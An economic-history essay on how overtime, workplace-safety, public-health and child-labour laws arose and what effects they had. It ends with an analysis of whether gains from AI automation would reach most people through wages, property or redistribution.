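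Employers can sometimes avoid the cost of an overtime law by cutting basic pay. Suppose a warehouse clerk works 48 hours at 26 cents an hour and earns $12.48. With time and a half for the last eight hours, the same week costs $13.52. If the employer cuts the basic rate to 24 cents, the cost returns to $12.48, and the clerk still works 48 hours. Costa found that employers did adjust basic pay, but not by enough to cancel the effect of the law.

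The Act also set a minimum wage of 25 cents, which would make the cut to 24 cents illegal, so the wage and hours rules each made the other harder to evade. The minimum wage affected the South most because wages were lowest there. Costa (2000) estimates that the share of Southerners working over 40 hours fell by 23% for men and 43% for women, more than in the North. The shorter week did not lead to more jobs, although many of its supporters had hoped it would spread the work.

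Since the war, rising pay has not reliably produced more leisure. Between 1950 and 1979, annual hours per employee fell by about 11% in the United States and by 22% across twelve West European countries. At Kellogg's, which had introduced a six-hour day in the Depression, 87% of women and 71% of men voted to return to it in 1946. By 1957 most departments had chosen eight hours, and workers later said they had wanted the money for consumer goods. Employers also had reason to prefer long shifts, because health insurance costs the same however many hours an employee works. Laws and union agreements on paid holidays probably explain some of the larger fall in Europe, although higher incomes helped make those holidays affordable.

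### Safer work

Steam power made work more dangerous in several ways. One engine drove a whole mill through shafts and belts, so a spinner whose sleeve caught in a belt could not stop it. Boilers exploded. Steam pumps and winding engines let owners dig deeper pits, where there was more gas and more rock overhead. American railwaymen stood between wagons to couple them and climbed along the roofs of moving freight trains to turn the brakes by hand.

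Safer equipment often existed long before employers used it widely. By the mid-1870s, American inventors had patented an air brake that the driver could operate and a coupler that locked by itself. Railways soon fitted air brakes to passenger trains, but many freight trains still lacked them in 1893, when Congress required both devices. Passengers could switch to another railway much more easily than brakemen could.

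For most of the nineteenth century, an injured worker who wanted compensation had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Courts often rejected the claim because the worker had been careless, another worker had caused the accident, or the injured worker had known the job was dangerous. Suppose an unfenced machine injures one worker a year, each injury costs the worker $500, and a fence costs $200 a year. If an injured worker has a one-in-ten chance of winning in court, the owner expects to pay $50 a year and does not buy the fence.

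Workers' compensation, which most American states introduced in the 1910s, required employers to pay for injuries no matter who was at fault. If the law awards $300 for the injury, the fence saves the owner $100 a year. The worker gets money without a lawsuit, although not the full $500. Compensation works best for hazards that an employer can remove. In a coal mine, where men worked far apart and a foreman saw each one only briefly, safety depended more on the miner's own care, and compensation may have slightly weakened his incentive to take it. If an insurer charges every firm the same premium, the owner has much less reason to buy the fence.

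Fishback, Holmes and Allen (2008) compiled state labour laws in *Lifting the Curse of Dimensionality*. They show that between 1869 and 1880 many mining states required only basic precautions, such as ventilation and maps of the workings. In the 1880s some states began to appoint inspectors of mines, factories and boilers, who could refer employers for prosecution. Many of the laws did not cover farm workers or domestic servants.

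### The California inspections

It is hard to tell from such records whether inspectors prevented accidents. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so a simple comparison can make inspections appear to cause injuries. They also visit after bad years, which are often followed by better ones anyway, and this makes inspections look more effective than they are. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), ordinary comparison studies of inspections can be highly inaccurate for such reasons.

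California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which makes it easier to isolate their effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

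The inspections probably prevented some serious injuries, rather than just leading firms to stop reporting minor ones. Minor injuries cost little, so hiding them would have reduced the reported number of injuries by a larger percentage than their cost. Instead, the cost fell by almost three times as much as the number. The evidence on jobs is weaker, because a sample of 818 workplaces could easily miss a small loss of jobs.

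The result counts against the view that employers already make workplaces as safe as it pays them to. These firms operated in one of the richest places in the world, had reason to keep their insurance premiums down and could buy any safety device on the market, yet an inspection still reduced their costs. Some had probably overlooked hazards that were cheap to fix. The trial does not show how much of the long decline in accidents came from inspection, because it measured the effect of an extra visit in a state that already had safety laws. Much of the decline must have come from people moving out of mines and into offices.

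### Why people in cities stopped dying young

Early industrial cities were much deadlier than the countryside. In the late nineteenth century, infant mortality in the United States was 140% higher in cities, according to PRB, an American population research organisation. Britain's death rate fell by almost 20% between 1851 and 1900, while local councils spent heavily on water and sewers. Chapman, an economist at New York University Abu Dhabi, notes that the timing makes it natural to credit the spending, but incomes and diets also improved in those decades.

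Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine at Birmingham, argued by elimination that deaths fell mainly because people ate better. Most of the fall came before doctors had effective drugs, and much of it was in tuberculosis and other airborne diseases, which drains do not prevent. If he was right, the gain was largely a result of economic growth.

In *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline c. 1850-1914*, Szreter re-examined McKeown's evidence and questioned whether the argument held together. Szreter credited the decline to local reformers, who cleaned up drinking water, removed waste and regulated food markets. *Public health, nutrition and the decline of mortality* (2004) partly defends McKeown, treating nutrition as one of several causes that affected each other. The effects of nutrition and public health reform are hard to separate because a well-fed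 child is more likely to survive diarrhoea, and repeated diarrhoea reduces how much food a child absorbs.

Better data on English towns support Szreter's view of sewers. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, measured how much each town invested in sewers and water supply between 1845 and 1909. Towns that had invested more in sewers had larger falls in mortality after 1880, and the size of the effect depended on how much they had invested in water. Investment in water was associated with fewer infant and child deaths before the mid-1880s, but much less strongly afterwards.

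### Why the clean-water estimate shrank

The largest claim for public action comes from Cutler and Miller's *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, a study of 13 big US cities from 1900 to 1936. They estimated that clean water caused nearly half of the fall in total mortality and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality. They also estimated that it cost about $500 per year of life saved, in 2003 dollars, and that its benefits to society were more than 23 times its cost.

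Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline*, studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found much smaller effects than Cutler and Miller had. Filtering the water sharply reduced deaths from typhoid and cut infant mortality by 11–12%. Its effect on total mortality was only 1–2%, which could have been chance. Chlorinating the water, treating sewage and setting standards for milk had no clear effect on mortality in these cities as a whole. Anderson and colleagues then reanalyzed Cutler and Miller's data to find out why the two studies disagreed.

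| Estimated effect of filtering the water | All deaths | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller's original figures | Down 15% | Down 35% |
| After correcting errors in the data | Down 12% | Down 12% |
| With one method of estimating population in every year | Down 8% | Down 12% |
| Anderson and colleagues' 25 cities | Down 1–2% | Down 11–12% |

Most of the change for infants came from one mistake. For nine cities between 1910 and 1917, Cutler and Miller had separate figures for white and Black infants. They multiplied each group's number of deaths by its share of the population, which is correct only for death rates. In a hypothetical city that is 90% white and has 900 white and 100 Black infant deaths, this gives 810 plus 10, or 820 deaths instead of 1,000. If the city had just started to filter its water, the 180 missing deaths would look like lives saved. In all, 79 of the 410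 infant death counts were wrong. Cutler and Miller acknowledged the error.

The disagreement about total deaths is harder to settle because nobody counted city populations between censuses. The Census Bureau calculated its published death rates for 1910 to 1917 by assuming that cities were still growing as they had between 1900 and 1910, but Detroit was growing much faster. The bureau's method gives Detroit just over 600,000 people in 1917, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. The same number of deaths is therefore a rate of 1,894 per 100,000 by the first method and 1,405 by the second.

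Cutler and Miller used the bureau's rates up to 1917 and the straight-line method afterwards, so Detroit's death rate appears to fall sharply when the method changes. A city that filtered its water soon after the change would seem to have benefited far more than it did. Anderson and colleagues used the straight-line method throughout. This is safer because the bureau made its estimates before the 1920 census showed how wrong some of them were.

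The two teams also disagree about when filtration began. Philadelphia opened filter plants in stages from 1902 and finished the largest in 1909. Anderson and colleagues dated filtration there to 1906, while Cutler and Miller used 1908 and now prefer 1909. Cutler and Miller tried all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' dates, and every result fell within the margin of error of their own estimate. With only 13 cities, though, that margin is wide, so the test was easy to pass.

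After correcting the clear mistakes, Cutler and Miller (2022) still attribute 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration, down from 43% originally, but they accept that the effect on infants is smaller. The 38% depends on the mixed population figures. With consistent figures, their method shows filtration reducing mortality by about 8%, roughly a quarter of the total decline of 30%. A later paper by Cutler and two other economists, using the same 13 cities, found a reduction of only about 4%. The smaller estimates are therefore more convincing for these cities and years.

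However, those cities and years are a narrow test of public health, because by the early 1900s every major American city already had sewers and mortality had been falling for decades. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of 60 Massachusetts towns between 1880 and 1920, in which clean water and sewers together accounted for about a third of the decline in child mortality and nearly half of the decline in infant mortality. *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024) reviewed studies from several countries and concluded that infant mortality fell by about 10–30% after towns got clean water and sanitation. Gallardo-Albarrán warns that most of these studies compare places that built these systems at different times, which can give misleading results if the benefits grow over the years.

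### Harm that people could not see

These three histories suggest that public action mattered more when people could not detect a danger or could not avoid it alone. Workers know how long their shifts are and can look for shorter ones when jobs are plentiful, which fits Whaples's finding that a tight labour market did most to shorten the week. They find it much harder to judge how risky a machine is, and a family cannot see whether its water carries typhoid.

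Customers judged water by what they could see and taste. Engineers first developed filters to remove colour and cloudiness, and many small American towns refused chlorine because of its taste and smell. Private companies supplied almost 90% of London households by 1830, but it took almost another 80 years for most homes to have a constant and reliable supply. Gallardo-Albarrán cites a study that attributes nearly 20% of the fall in typhoid deaths between 1869 and 1910 to English towns taking over their waterworks. Public and private suppliers had access to the same pumps and pipes, so ownership seems to have affected how well they used them.

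Not every measure against a hidden danger worked. In 1905 Boston limited milk to 500,000 bacteria per cubic centimetre, and most big cities copied it, but the re-analysis found no clear effect on deaths. Some cities enforced the limits weakly. Deaths from tuberculosis fell from 194 per 100,000 Americans in 1900 to 71 in 1930. Anderson, Charles and Rees report in NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* that campaigns against the disease contributed little to the fall, although state sanatoriums cut tuberculosis deaths by almost 4%. Better food and housing may have done more, as McKeown would have expected.

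Filters, vaccines and railway brakes are all technologies, so it makes little sense to ask whether technology or government saved the people they protected. Steam pumps and iron pipes could supply a whole city with water. Hamburg had such a system in 1892 but did not filter the water, and cholera killed thousands. Neighbouring Altona took its water from the same river, filtered it, and escaped the epidemic. Smallpox vaccine was available from about 1800, but Parliament made it free only in 1840 and compulsory for infants in 1853. Vaccinating a child also protects the neighbours, a benefit that a parent deciding whether to pay for the vaccine has little reason to consider.

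Public water supply could also reach people who could not protect themselves. Anderson, Charles, Rees and another economist found that chlorination had no visible effect on white infant mortality in American cities but reduced Black infant mortality by 9%. They suggest that Black families were less able to afford to boil or disinfect their water, or that their children were less well nourished. The historian Werner Troesken argued that cities gave Black residents fairly equal access to water partly because white residents lived close to them and feared catching diseases from them.

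## Why were the laws passed when they were?

The cities Troesken studied piped clean water to Black residents partly because white residents gained from it too. Economists have tried to explain child labour laws similarly, by asking which groups gained from a ban and when they became strong enough to get one. If new machines changed who gained from a ban, technology helped to cause the laws, and the choice between technology and regulation is partly a false one.

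The simplest version of this idea is that people demand protective laws as they get richer. Huberman and Meissner (2009) describe this as the widely accepted view in *Riding the Wave of Trade*. Doepke and Zilibotti (2005) give a more exact version in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, in which machines affect support for the laws by changing family size.

### Two children or six

In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, children compete with unskilled adults for work. Banning child labour raises unskilled adults' pay by making their labour scarcer, but parents whose children work lose their children's earnings.

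In the model's worked version, a couple has either two children or six, and a working child earns a tenth of an unskilled adult's wage. Suppose that each parent earns 10 shillings a week and that a ban on child labour would raise this to 12. A couple with six working children opposes the ban because its income would fall from 26 shillings to 24. A couple with two working children supports it because its income would rise from 22 to 24. A couple whose two children are already at school would gain the full 4 shillings. Parents in the model also care about future wages, which makes a ban somewhat more attractive than the change in income alone would. Skilled workers oppose it because they earn less when unskilled labour is scarce.

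In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, parents choose the size of their family once, when they are young. If child labour is legal, unskilled couples expect their children to work, have six, and then vote against a ban. If it is illegal, they have two, send them to school, and have little to gain from repeal. Two countries with the same machines and the same incomes can therefore keep opposite laws indefinitely. In Basu and Van's trap, Parliament could repeal the ban after a few years and the children would still stay at home. In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, the children would eventually go back to work after a repeal, but voters would not repeal the ban. When they made all families the same size, they found no level of technology at which both laws could last.

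A country moves from one situation to the other when technology raises the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. School then becomes a better investment, and young couples start to have two children instead of six. Older couples still depend on their children's wages, so a majority supports a ban on child labour only once there are enough small families. In the simulation, unskilled young couples make this change about 18 years after technology begins to shift, and the ban follows about 12 years later.

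In Doepke and Zilibotti's simulation, the share of children at work levels out at about 80% without a ban. The ban therefore accounts for four-fifths of the fall, even though new technology caused the ban. The 80% depends on the numbers they chose and on the assumption of perfect enforcement, so it is not an estimate for any real country.

They also use the simulation to question Moehling's finding that American age limits did little. Child labour in the model starts to fall before the ban, so comparing trends before and after would make a decisive law look unimportant. The warning is fair, but a law that had no effect would look unimportant too, so her result doesn't support their model either.

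### Does Britain fit?

Some of the British evidence fits Doepke and Zilibotti's model well. In the wage series they use, skilled workers earned about 2.5 times as much as unskilled workers around 1820. The gap peaked in 1850 and was back to its 1820 level by 1910. The birth rate peaked around 1820, began to fall before the 1833 Act, and fell much faster after 1880, the year school became compulsory everywhere. Workers also disagreed with each other, as the model predicts. The historian Hugh Cunningham found that the most stubborn defenders of child labour in Lancashire were working-class people, which embarrassed the union leaders.

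Doepke and Zilibotti's model describes the 1870s much better than 1833, when Parliament passed the first law with inspectors. Few workers could vote then, and the steep fall in births was nearly fifty years away. The majority vote in the model represents strikes and public campaigns as well as elections, but even so the model fits the early Acts badly. Doepke and Zilibotti themselves credit humanitarian groups with much of the early legislation and trade unions with most of the later laws.

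Children in the model either work or go to school, whereas for decades British half-timers did both. That may be one reason Parliament could act so early. A half-time rule let parents keep part of the child's wage, so they lost less than under a ban, and reformers did not have to wait for families to shrink.

The wage gap is uncertain too. Charles Feinstein, whose wage figures started much of the argument about Engels' pause, thought the gap widened less than this series shows. Doepke and Zilibotti answer that more people were getting an education, which should have narrowed the gap, so even a flat gap would mean that employers' demand for skilled workers was growing.

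American birth rates give the model some support. Eight states adopted a minimum working age of 14 before 1900, and fourteen did so only after 1910. In 1860 the two groups had almost the same birth rate, 30 and 29. By 1890 it was 25 in the early group and still 30 in the late one. But most of the late group were southern states, where families grew cotton, and cotton could explain both the large families and the late laws. Doepke and Zilibotti also compared 125 countries between 1960 and 1990. Countries with higher birth rates had more child labour, even after allowing for income and farming. The relationship was modest: a typical difference in birth rates between countries went with a difference of 2.5 percentage points in child labour, while the typical difference in child labour was 15 points.

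### Did some mill owners want the law?

Owners had more political power than workers in 1833, so Doepke and Zilibotti use a second version of their model to ask whether owners would veto a ban on child labour. Owners lose at first because the workforce shrinks. If technology rewards skill strongly enough, they recover within a few years because the next generation of workers is better educated; otherwise they lose permanently. Doepke and Zilibotti find little evidence that owners campaigned for child labour laws, and suggest only that some may have resisted them less.

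Marvel (1977) goes further in *Factory Regulation*, claiming that owners of steam-powered mills gained from the 1833 Act at the expense of rivals who used water power. By Nardinelli's estimates, a steam mill with 100 workers would employ 14 children and a water mill of the same size 21. If the Act added, say, £2 a year to the cost of employing each child, the steam mill would pay £28 more and the water mill £42 more. If some mills then cut production, and the price of yarn rose enough to bring each mill an extra £35, the steam mill would be £7 better off and the water mill £7 worse off. Limits on hours may also have hurt the water mills, which needed long days to catch up after stopping for lack of water.

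The example also shows that the advantage could be small. The example depends on Nardinelli's gap between the two kinds of mill, which Galbi's comparison of cotton towns calls into question. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, describes small mills and water mills as the worst in every respect in 1833 but already dying out. If they were dying out, steam owners had less reason to seek Parliament's help against them.

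The owners' behaviour is mixed evidence for Marvel's argument. Most of those whom Senior met in 1837 accepted the substance of the Act, as the argument predicts. But Horner prosecuted many owners in Lancashire, where steam was common, and owners later organised against the factory laws. The prosecuted owners' offences do not refute Marvel, because an owner can want a rule for his rivals and break it himself. Still, the Act's likely effect on water mills does not show why Parliament passed it, since a group can gain from a law without having brought it about.

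### Campaigners and officials

Most of the people who demanded a law in 1833 did not own steam mills. Richard Oastler managed a Yorkshire estate, Michael Sadler was a Tory MP, and Lord Ashley, who took over the cause in Parliament, was an evangelical Christian. Northern workers organised committees to demand a ten-hour day for everyone under 18, knowing that mills could not run without young workers, so adults would go home earlier too.

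In 1832 Sadler chaired a Commons committee that heard harrowing evidence from mill workers. Owners complained that it had heard only one side, and the government sent out commissioners to collect its own evidence. The 1833 Act gave young children more protection than the campaigners had asked for, but adult workers got almost nothing, because mills could keep them working long hours by using children in relays. If workers had been strong enough to impose the law they wanted, as in Doepke and Zilibotti's model, they would have had the ten-hour day in 1833 instead of 1847.

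Extending the vote did not help at first either. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and at the next election Sadler lost at Leeds to two opponents, one of them from a family of flax-mill owners. Working men in the towns got the vote in 1867, the same year that Parliament extended the factory laws to most other trades. Extending the vote may therefore have mattered for the later laws, but it cannot explain those of the 1830s and 1840s.

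Campaigners also affected how officials applied the law. According to the history blog *factory reform in 1840s revised version* (richardjohnbr, 2011), the inspectors at first deferred to leading employers but became more independent under pressure from public agitation.

*History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman, 2017) traces the earliest American child labor laws to the belief of New England's Puritans that people needed to read the Bible to be saved, and to the view that a democracy needed educated citizens. Connecticut required factory children to learn reading, writing and arithmetic in 1813, when the United States had few factories and no large class of industrial workers to demand such a law.

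Prussia passed its 1839 child labour law without the backing of workers' organisations or a national parliament. The law barred children under nine from factories and mines, limited those under 16 to ten hours a day, and required three years of schooling before a child could start work. Anderson's *Ideas in action* uses the ministries' own papers to find out who wanted it. Officials had been investigating child labour since 1817, which counts against the common explanation that the army needed healthy recruits. A general did report in 1828 that factory districts were failing to meet their recruitment quotas, and the king ordered his ministers to act, but they largely ignored him.

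Prussia's education minister, Karl von Altenstein, surveyed the industrial districts in 1824 and found that children as young as six were working at night and that days of 11 to 14 hours were common. He wanted a law because he thought factory work ruined children's health and kept them out of school. Every minister concerned had to agree, and the interior minister blocked the proposal for years because he feared British competition. A provincial governor's plan of 1835 became law in 1839. In the industrial town of Sieg, parents protested outside the mayor's house because the law cut their children's working hours. Prussia was poorer than Britain and had no working-class majority in favour of the law, but it limited child labour only six years after Britain's first effective Act.

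### How a rich country rejected a law

In the 1920s, the United States was among the richest countries in the world but could not pass a lasting national child labor law. Congress had passed a national law in 1916 by overwhelming margins, but the Supreme Court struck down that law and a second one. Reformers then proposed a constitutional amendment that would let Congress "limit, regulate, and prohibit" the work of anyone under 18. *Protection versus the Self-Made Man* (Berger, 2026) describes the amendment's defeat.

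The decisive defeat for the child labour amendment came in November 1924 in Massachusetts, where voters rejected it heavily. The state had limited young children's working hours as early as 1842 and was known for strong protection of workers, and political observers had expected the amendment to pass there. Massachusetts already had its own limits, so the result was not a vote for child labour. But its textile mills competed with southern mills that faced much weaker rules. If owners usually seek laws that burden their rivals, as in Marvel's account, Massachusetts should have been one of the easiest states to win.

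Opponents of the amendment talked mainly about teenage boys. They described a strapping lad of 17 who supported his widowed mother, and warned that the government might stop boys from working on the family farm. Harvard's president argued that boys who did not learn to work turned to crime, and the Archbishop of Boston also opposed the amendment. Fear of communism made federal power look more dangerous. The amendment banned nothing, but its supporters could not promise what a future Congress would do with it. Senator Clarence Dill, who strongly supported it, wanted to lower the age because he feared the limit of 18 would defeat it. Many states already had rules for girls up to 18, with little controversy, so a narrower text might have succeeded.

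In the southern states, resistance came from people with a direct interest in children's wages. In 1905 reformers in North Carolina tried to raise the minimum working age from 12 to 14 for girls and for children who could not read. Three-quarters of the state's spinners were under 14, and the head of the manufacturers' association said the change would close every mill. The bill got no votes. In South Carolina, mill owners organised a petition against reform that 3,000 employees signed, including 100 children who could only mark it with an X. The owners presumably pressured many of them, but Doepke and Zilibotti's model also implies that families whose children worked would oppose reform.

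The child labor law that lasted came in 1938, when Americans were still poorer than they had been in 1929. Nearly 20% of workers were unemployed, and unions argued that keeping teenagers out of jobs would leave more for adults. Workers have the same motive in Doepke and Zilibotti's model, but in 1938 a slump, rather than growth, had strengthened it. The new law also set its age limits at 14 and 16 and exempted much farm work, which removed some of the objections that had defeated the amendment.

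### Same income, different decade

Huberman and Meissner collected the dates of labour laws in 22 countries up to the First World War. The table shows when some of these countries adopted a minimum working age of 12, along with their income per person in 1900, measured in 1990 international dollars.

| Country | Income per person, 1900 | Minimum age of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $4,492 | 1901 |
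| Denmark | $3,017 | 1901 |
| Germany | $2,985 | 1853 |
| Austria | $2,882 | 1885 |
| France | $2,876 | 1871 |
| Argentina | $2,756 | None before 1914 |
| Norway | $1,877 | 1892 |
| Spain | $1,789 | None before 1914 |
| Italy | $1,785 | 1907 |
| Hungary | $1,682 | 1884 |
| Finland | $1,668 | 1889 |

Denmark and Germany had almost the same income in 1900, but their laws setting a minimum working age of 12 came 48 years apart. Britain was the richest country in the table and one of the last to set the minimum at 12, although it had inspectors decades before most of the others. Comparing these dates exaggerates some differences, because countries had earlier laws with lower age limits. Denmark's first law dates from 1873. Doepke and Zilibotti also date Germany's limit of 12 to 1878, because the 1853 law was Prussian. Enforcement varied too, and around 1914 Italy had one factory inspector for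 every 52,000 workers, while Norway had one for every 4,400.

Huberman and Meissner found no reliable link between a country's income and the order in which it legislated across all five kinds of law they studied. They argue that trade spread many of the laws. A country that protected its workers wanted its competitors to do the same, and could threaten to shut out their goods. France, for example, gave Italy easier access to its market in 1904 in return for better labour standards.

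But this held only for cheaper measures, such as inspection and accident compensation. Limits on the work of women and children cost employers more, and Huberman and Meissner found no effect of trade on their adoption. Richer countries and those where more people voted were more likely to adopt them. In any one year, a country had about a 3% chance of copying a given partner's limits on women's or children's work, and they estimate that doubling its income per person would have added roughly two percentage points. Growth therefore made a country more likely to pass a child labour law in any given year, but a country could easily be rich for decades without one.

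Competition sometimes led countries to loosen their limits on child labor. Finland limited children aged 12 to 14 to six and a half hours a day in 1889, then raised the limit to eight and a half in 1891 after its exporters complained. Sweden responded by letting 13-year-olds work ten hours instead of six.

### Who paid for the delay

Even when growth created support for a law, the delay could last decades. In Doepke and Zilibotti's simulation it lasts about thirty years, because parents who already have six children do not change their minds. Prussia took 22 years from its first inquiry to its law, partly because one minister could block it. In the United States, 22 years also passed between the 1916 law and the 1938 law. A child is aged 10 to 13 for four years, so a 22-year delay affects more than five successive groups of children.

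Children lost the most from the delay, and they had no vote. Milner's finding that miners' sons got better jobs after the 1860 Mining Act implies that boys born a few years too early missed that chance. Unskilled adults without working children also lost, because they competed with children for jobs. Parents with many working children gained in the short run, as did owners who relied on cheap labour. Doepke and Zilibotti conclude that a ban is more likely to work and to win support if governments also make schools cheaper and easier to reach, because parents then give up less by obeying it.

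Some children waited much longer than others for legal protection. In 1920, 14% of Black girls aged 10 to 13 in the United States had jobs, compared with 2% of native-born white girls. Most Black children who worked did so on farms or in other people's homes. The 1916 law did not cover those jobs, and the 1938 law still exempted much of the farm work.

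## Will AI's gains reach most people without new policy?

From about 1830, British workers' pay kept up with output because employers needed people to operate looms, keep accounts and run railways. This was decades before most workers had a secure union or a vote. Customers at home and abroad also gained from cheaper cloth. Few working families owned shares, and public pensions came much later.

AI's gains could reach people in the same ways past gains did, through higher pay, lower prices, income from property and public spending. For most families, pay has mattered most, and full automation would threaten it.

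### Why full automation could break the link with pay

Earlier machines took over some tasks, and the tasks left to people often became more valuable. If software draws plans for houses at almost no cost, houses become cheaper, more people order one, and builders can charge more. Under full automation, robots can also do the building. If a robot costs £4 an hour, few clients will pay a person more than about £4 for the same work. When the robot's cost falls to £1, the builder's pay falls too. Moving to another trade does not help, because machines are cheaper there as well.

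Cheaper houses would make up for some of the lost pay. But robots and data centres also need land, energy and raw materials, which might not become cheaper as fast as robots. Someone earning £1 an hour would have to bid for these resources against the owners of the machines. Pay could therefore fall below what a person needs to live on, as Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize say.

If AI were scarce, people could still find decent work because its owners would save it for the most valuable jobs. Barnett and colleagues don't expect it to be scarce, since the number of digital workers could quickly reach trillions while the human workforce takes decades to grow. Some customers would still pay extra for a human nurse or musician, but that seems unlikely to provide a living for most of the population.

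The economist Betsey Stevenson compares AI with the steam engine, which made physical strength less valuable and thinking more valuable. People now fear that machines will replace every human skill at once. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson calls this mainly a problem of distribution. Her research finds that a given percentage rise in income goes with about the same rise in life satisfaction for rich and poor people. By that measure, an extra $10,000 for a household on $20,000 does about as much good as an extra $500,000 for a household on $1 million.

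### Mechanize's answer

Barnett and colleagues accept that pay would collapse after full automation, but argue that most people would still be better off, living on investments, property and government payments. They compare humanity in that future with the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce. Only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits, and they can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues forecast that AI and robots would do for everyone the work that migrants do for Qatari citizens.

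They consider a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They also expect that even small holdings would probably grow enough to live on. Most families already own a home or a retirement account.

Barnett and colleagues rely on redistribution to bring AI's gains to people who own almost nothing. In developed countries, public social spending has risen from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now. They argue that the rich could not stop this from continuing. Campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and if the rich could coordinate well enough to end redistribution, they would already have abolished progressive income tax.

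### Who owns enough to live on

The forecast about property depends on how much of it a family owns when its wages disappear. Suppose shares rise tenfold in value along with output and then pay 5% a year. A family that had $20,000 in shares before the rise would get $10,000 a year, while one that had $1,000 would get $500. A family that owns only its home would become richer on paper but would still need somewhere to live.

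In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of American families, about 58% owned shares, including those held in retirement accounts, which leaves about two in five with none. The poorest half of American households held only about 2.5% of household wealth. Even a family that owns shares may have to sell them if it loses its wages before the shares rise.

### Would redistribution continue by itself?

The century-long rise in social spending may not have come from growth alone. Over the same period, most adults in these countries gained the vote, unions grew, two world wars changed what governments could tax, and populations aged. Germany created a national old-age pension in 1889, when it was much poorer than Britain, which did not create one until 1908. The United States passed its Social Security Act in 1935, during the Depression. As with child labour laws, wealth made the spending affordable,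 but politics strongly influenced when it came. Social spending ranges from 15% to 35% among developed countries, which also suggests that a country can stay rich while spending far less than its neighbours.

Barnett and colleagues are right that the rich do not always win. But today's redistribution developed in economies where workers could strike and governments depended on their taxes. After full automation, people would keep their votes but lose both kinds of influence. Working children in the nineteenth century had neither the vote nor much bargaining power, and they waited decades for protection. Adults who could still vote would be in a stronger position than those children, but a weaker one than today's workers.

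Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, warn that governments funded by taxes on AI may stop caring about their citizens, as some oil states have. They claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, and Qatar is a counterexample to their general rule. But Qatar is not very reassuring either, because the migrants who do most of the work there don't share in its prosperity. Oil states vary in generosity, and their governments decide who counts as a citizen.

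### What existing taxes would collect

Barnett and colleagues reach their $150,000 figure by assuming that tax revenue would grow as fast as output. Irwin and colleagues point out that taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue, and that full automation would remove most labour tax revenue.

In an invented economy, output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, and spends the resulting 24 on public services. Automation then doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 20. The government keeps spending 24 on services and pays any extra revenue to workers.

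| | Tax revenue | Workers' income after tax and payments | Owners' income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 24 | 42 | 34 |
| After, with the same tax rates | 33 | 23 | 153 |
| After, with profits taxed at 26% | 53 | 43 | 133 |

If tax rates stay the same, workers lose almost half their income even though the economy has become twice as rich. Raising the tax on profits from 15% to 26% would restore workers' income, and owners would still have about four times as much as before.

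If output rises tenfold instead and wages disappear, the old 15% tax on profits raises 150. After paying 24 for services, the government could give workers 126, three times their original income. In this example, the old tax rates are enough to replace workers' original income once output has risen about 4.4 times. The Mechanize forecast is therefore most plausible if growth is enormous, and least plausible during a transition in which wages fall faster than output rises.

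Machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace add hardly any output. Most people could therefore lose their jobs to such machines without the huge gains in output that Barnett and colleagues say would have to accompany such losses.

### Nayebi's model

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2026), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how productive AI must become before a government could fund a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would cost about 11% of national income. Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that no new kinds of work appear. The government's revenue for the payment is the product of three numbers: the share of national income that goes to the owners of AI and other automation, the fraction left after operating costs, and the public's share of that remainder.

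Nayebi puts operating costs at 60% and the present public share at 14.5%, the effective US federal corporate tax rate. AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive at automated tasks as automation was before AI. If the public share rose to 33%, AI would need to be only 3.2 times as productive. He concludes that moderate increases in the public share can replace a great deal of technical progress.

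However, the 5.6 is inconsistent with his own budget. With a public share of 14.5% and costs of 60%, the government collects 5.8% of the owners' income. Even if the owners received all national income, that would pay for only about half of the transfer.

| Public share of AI income | Size of transfer | AI productivity needed, by Nayebi's formula | Owners' income needed, as a share of national income |
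|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 11% of national income | 5.6 times | 190%, which is impossible |
| 33% | 11% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 14.5% | 5% | 3.3 times | 86% |
| 33% | 5% | 1.9 times | 38% |

With these costs, the public share must be at least 27.5% to fund the full payment, however good AI becomes. Nayebi also applies this test to the published company tax rates of several other countries. Japan's 29.7% rate for large firms passes, but the rates in Sweden, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, between 9% and 22%, do not. Where the public share is below 27.5%, funding a payment of this size therefore requires raising it as well as better AI.

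The result is sensitive to the 60%, which Nayebi bases on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins and treats as very uncertain. If AI cost nothing to run, the present public share could fund the payment once owners received 76% of national income. Counting the taxes that owners pay on their dividends and spending, which he leaves out, would also raise the public share. But he budgets all the revenue from AI for the payment, and a government losing its taxes on wages would need some of that revenue for schools and hospitals.

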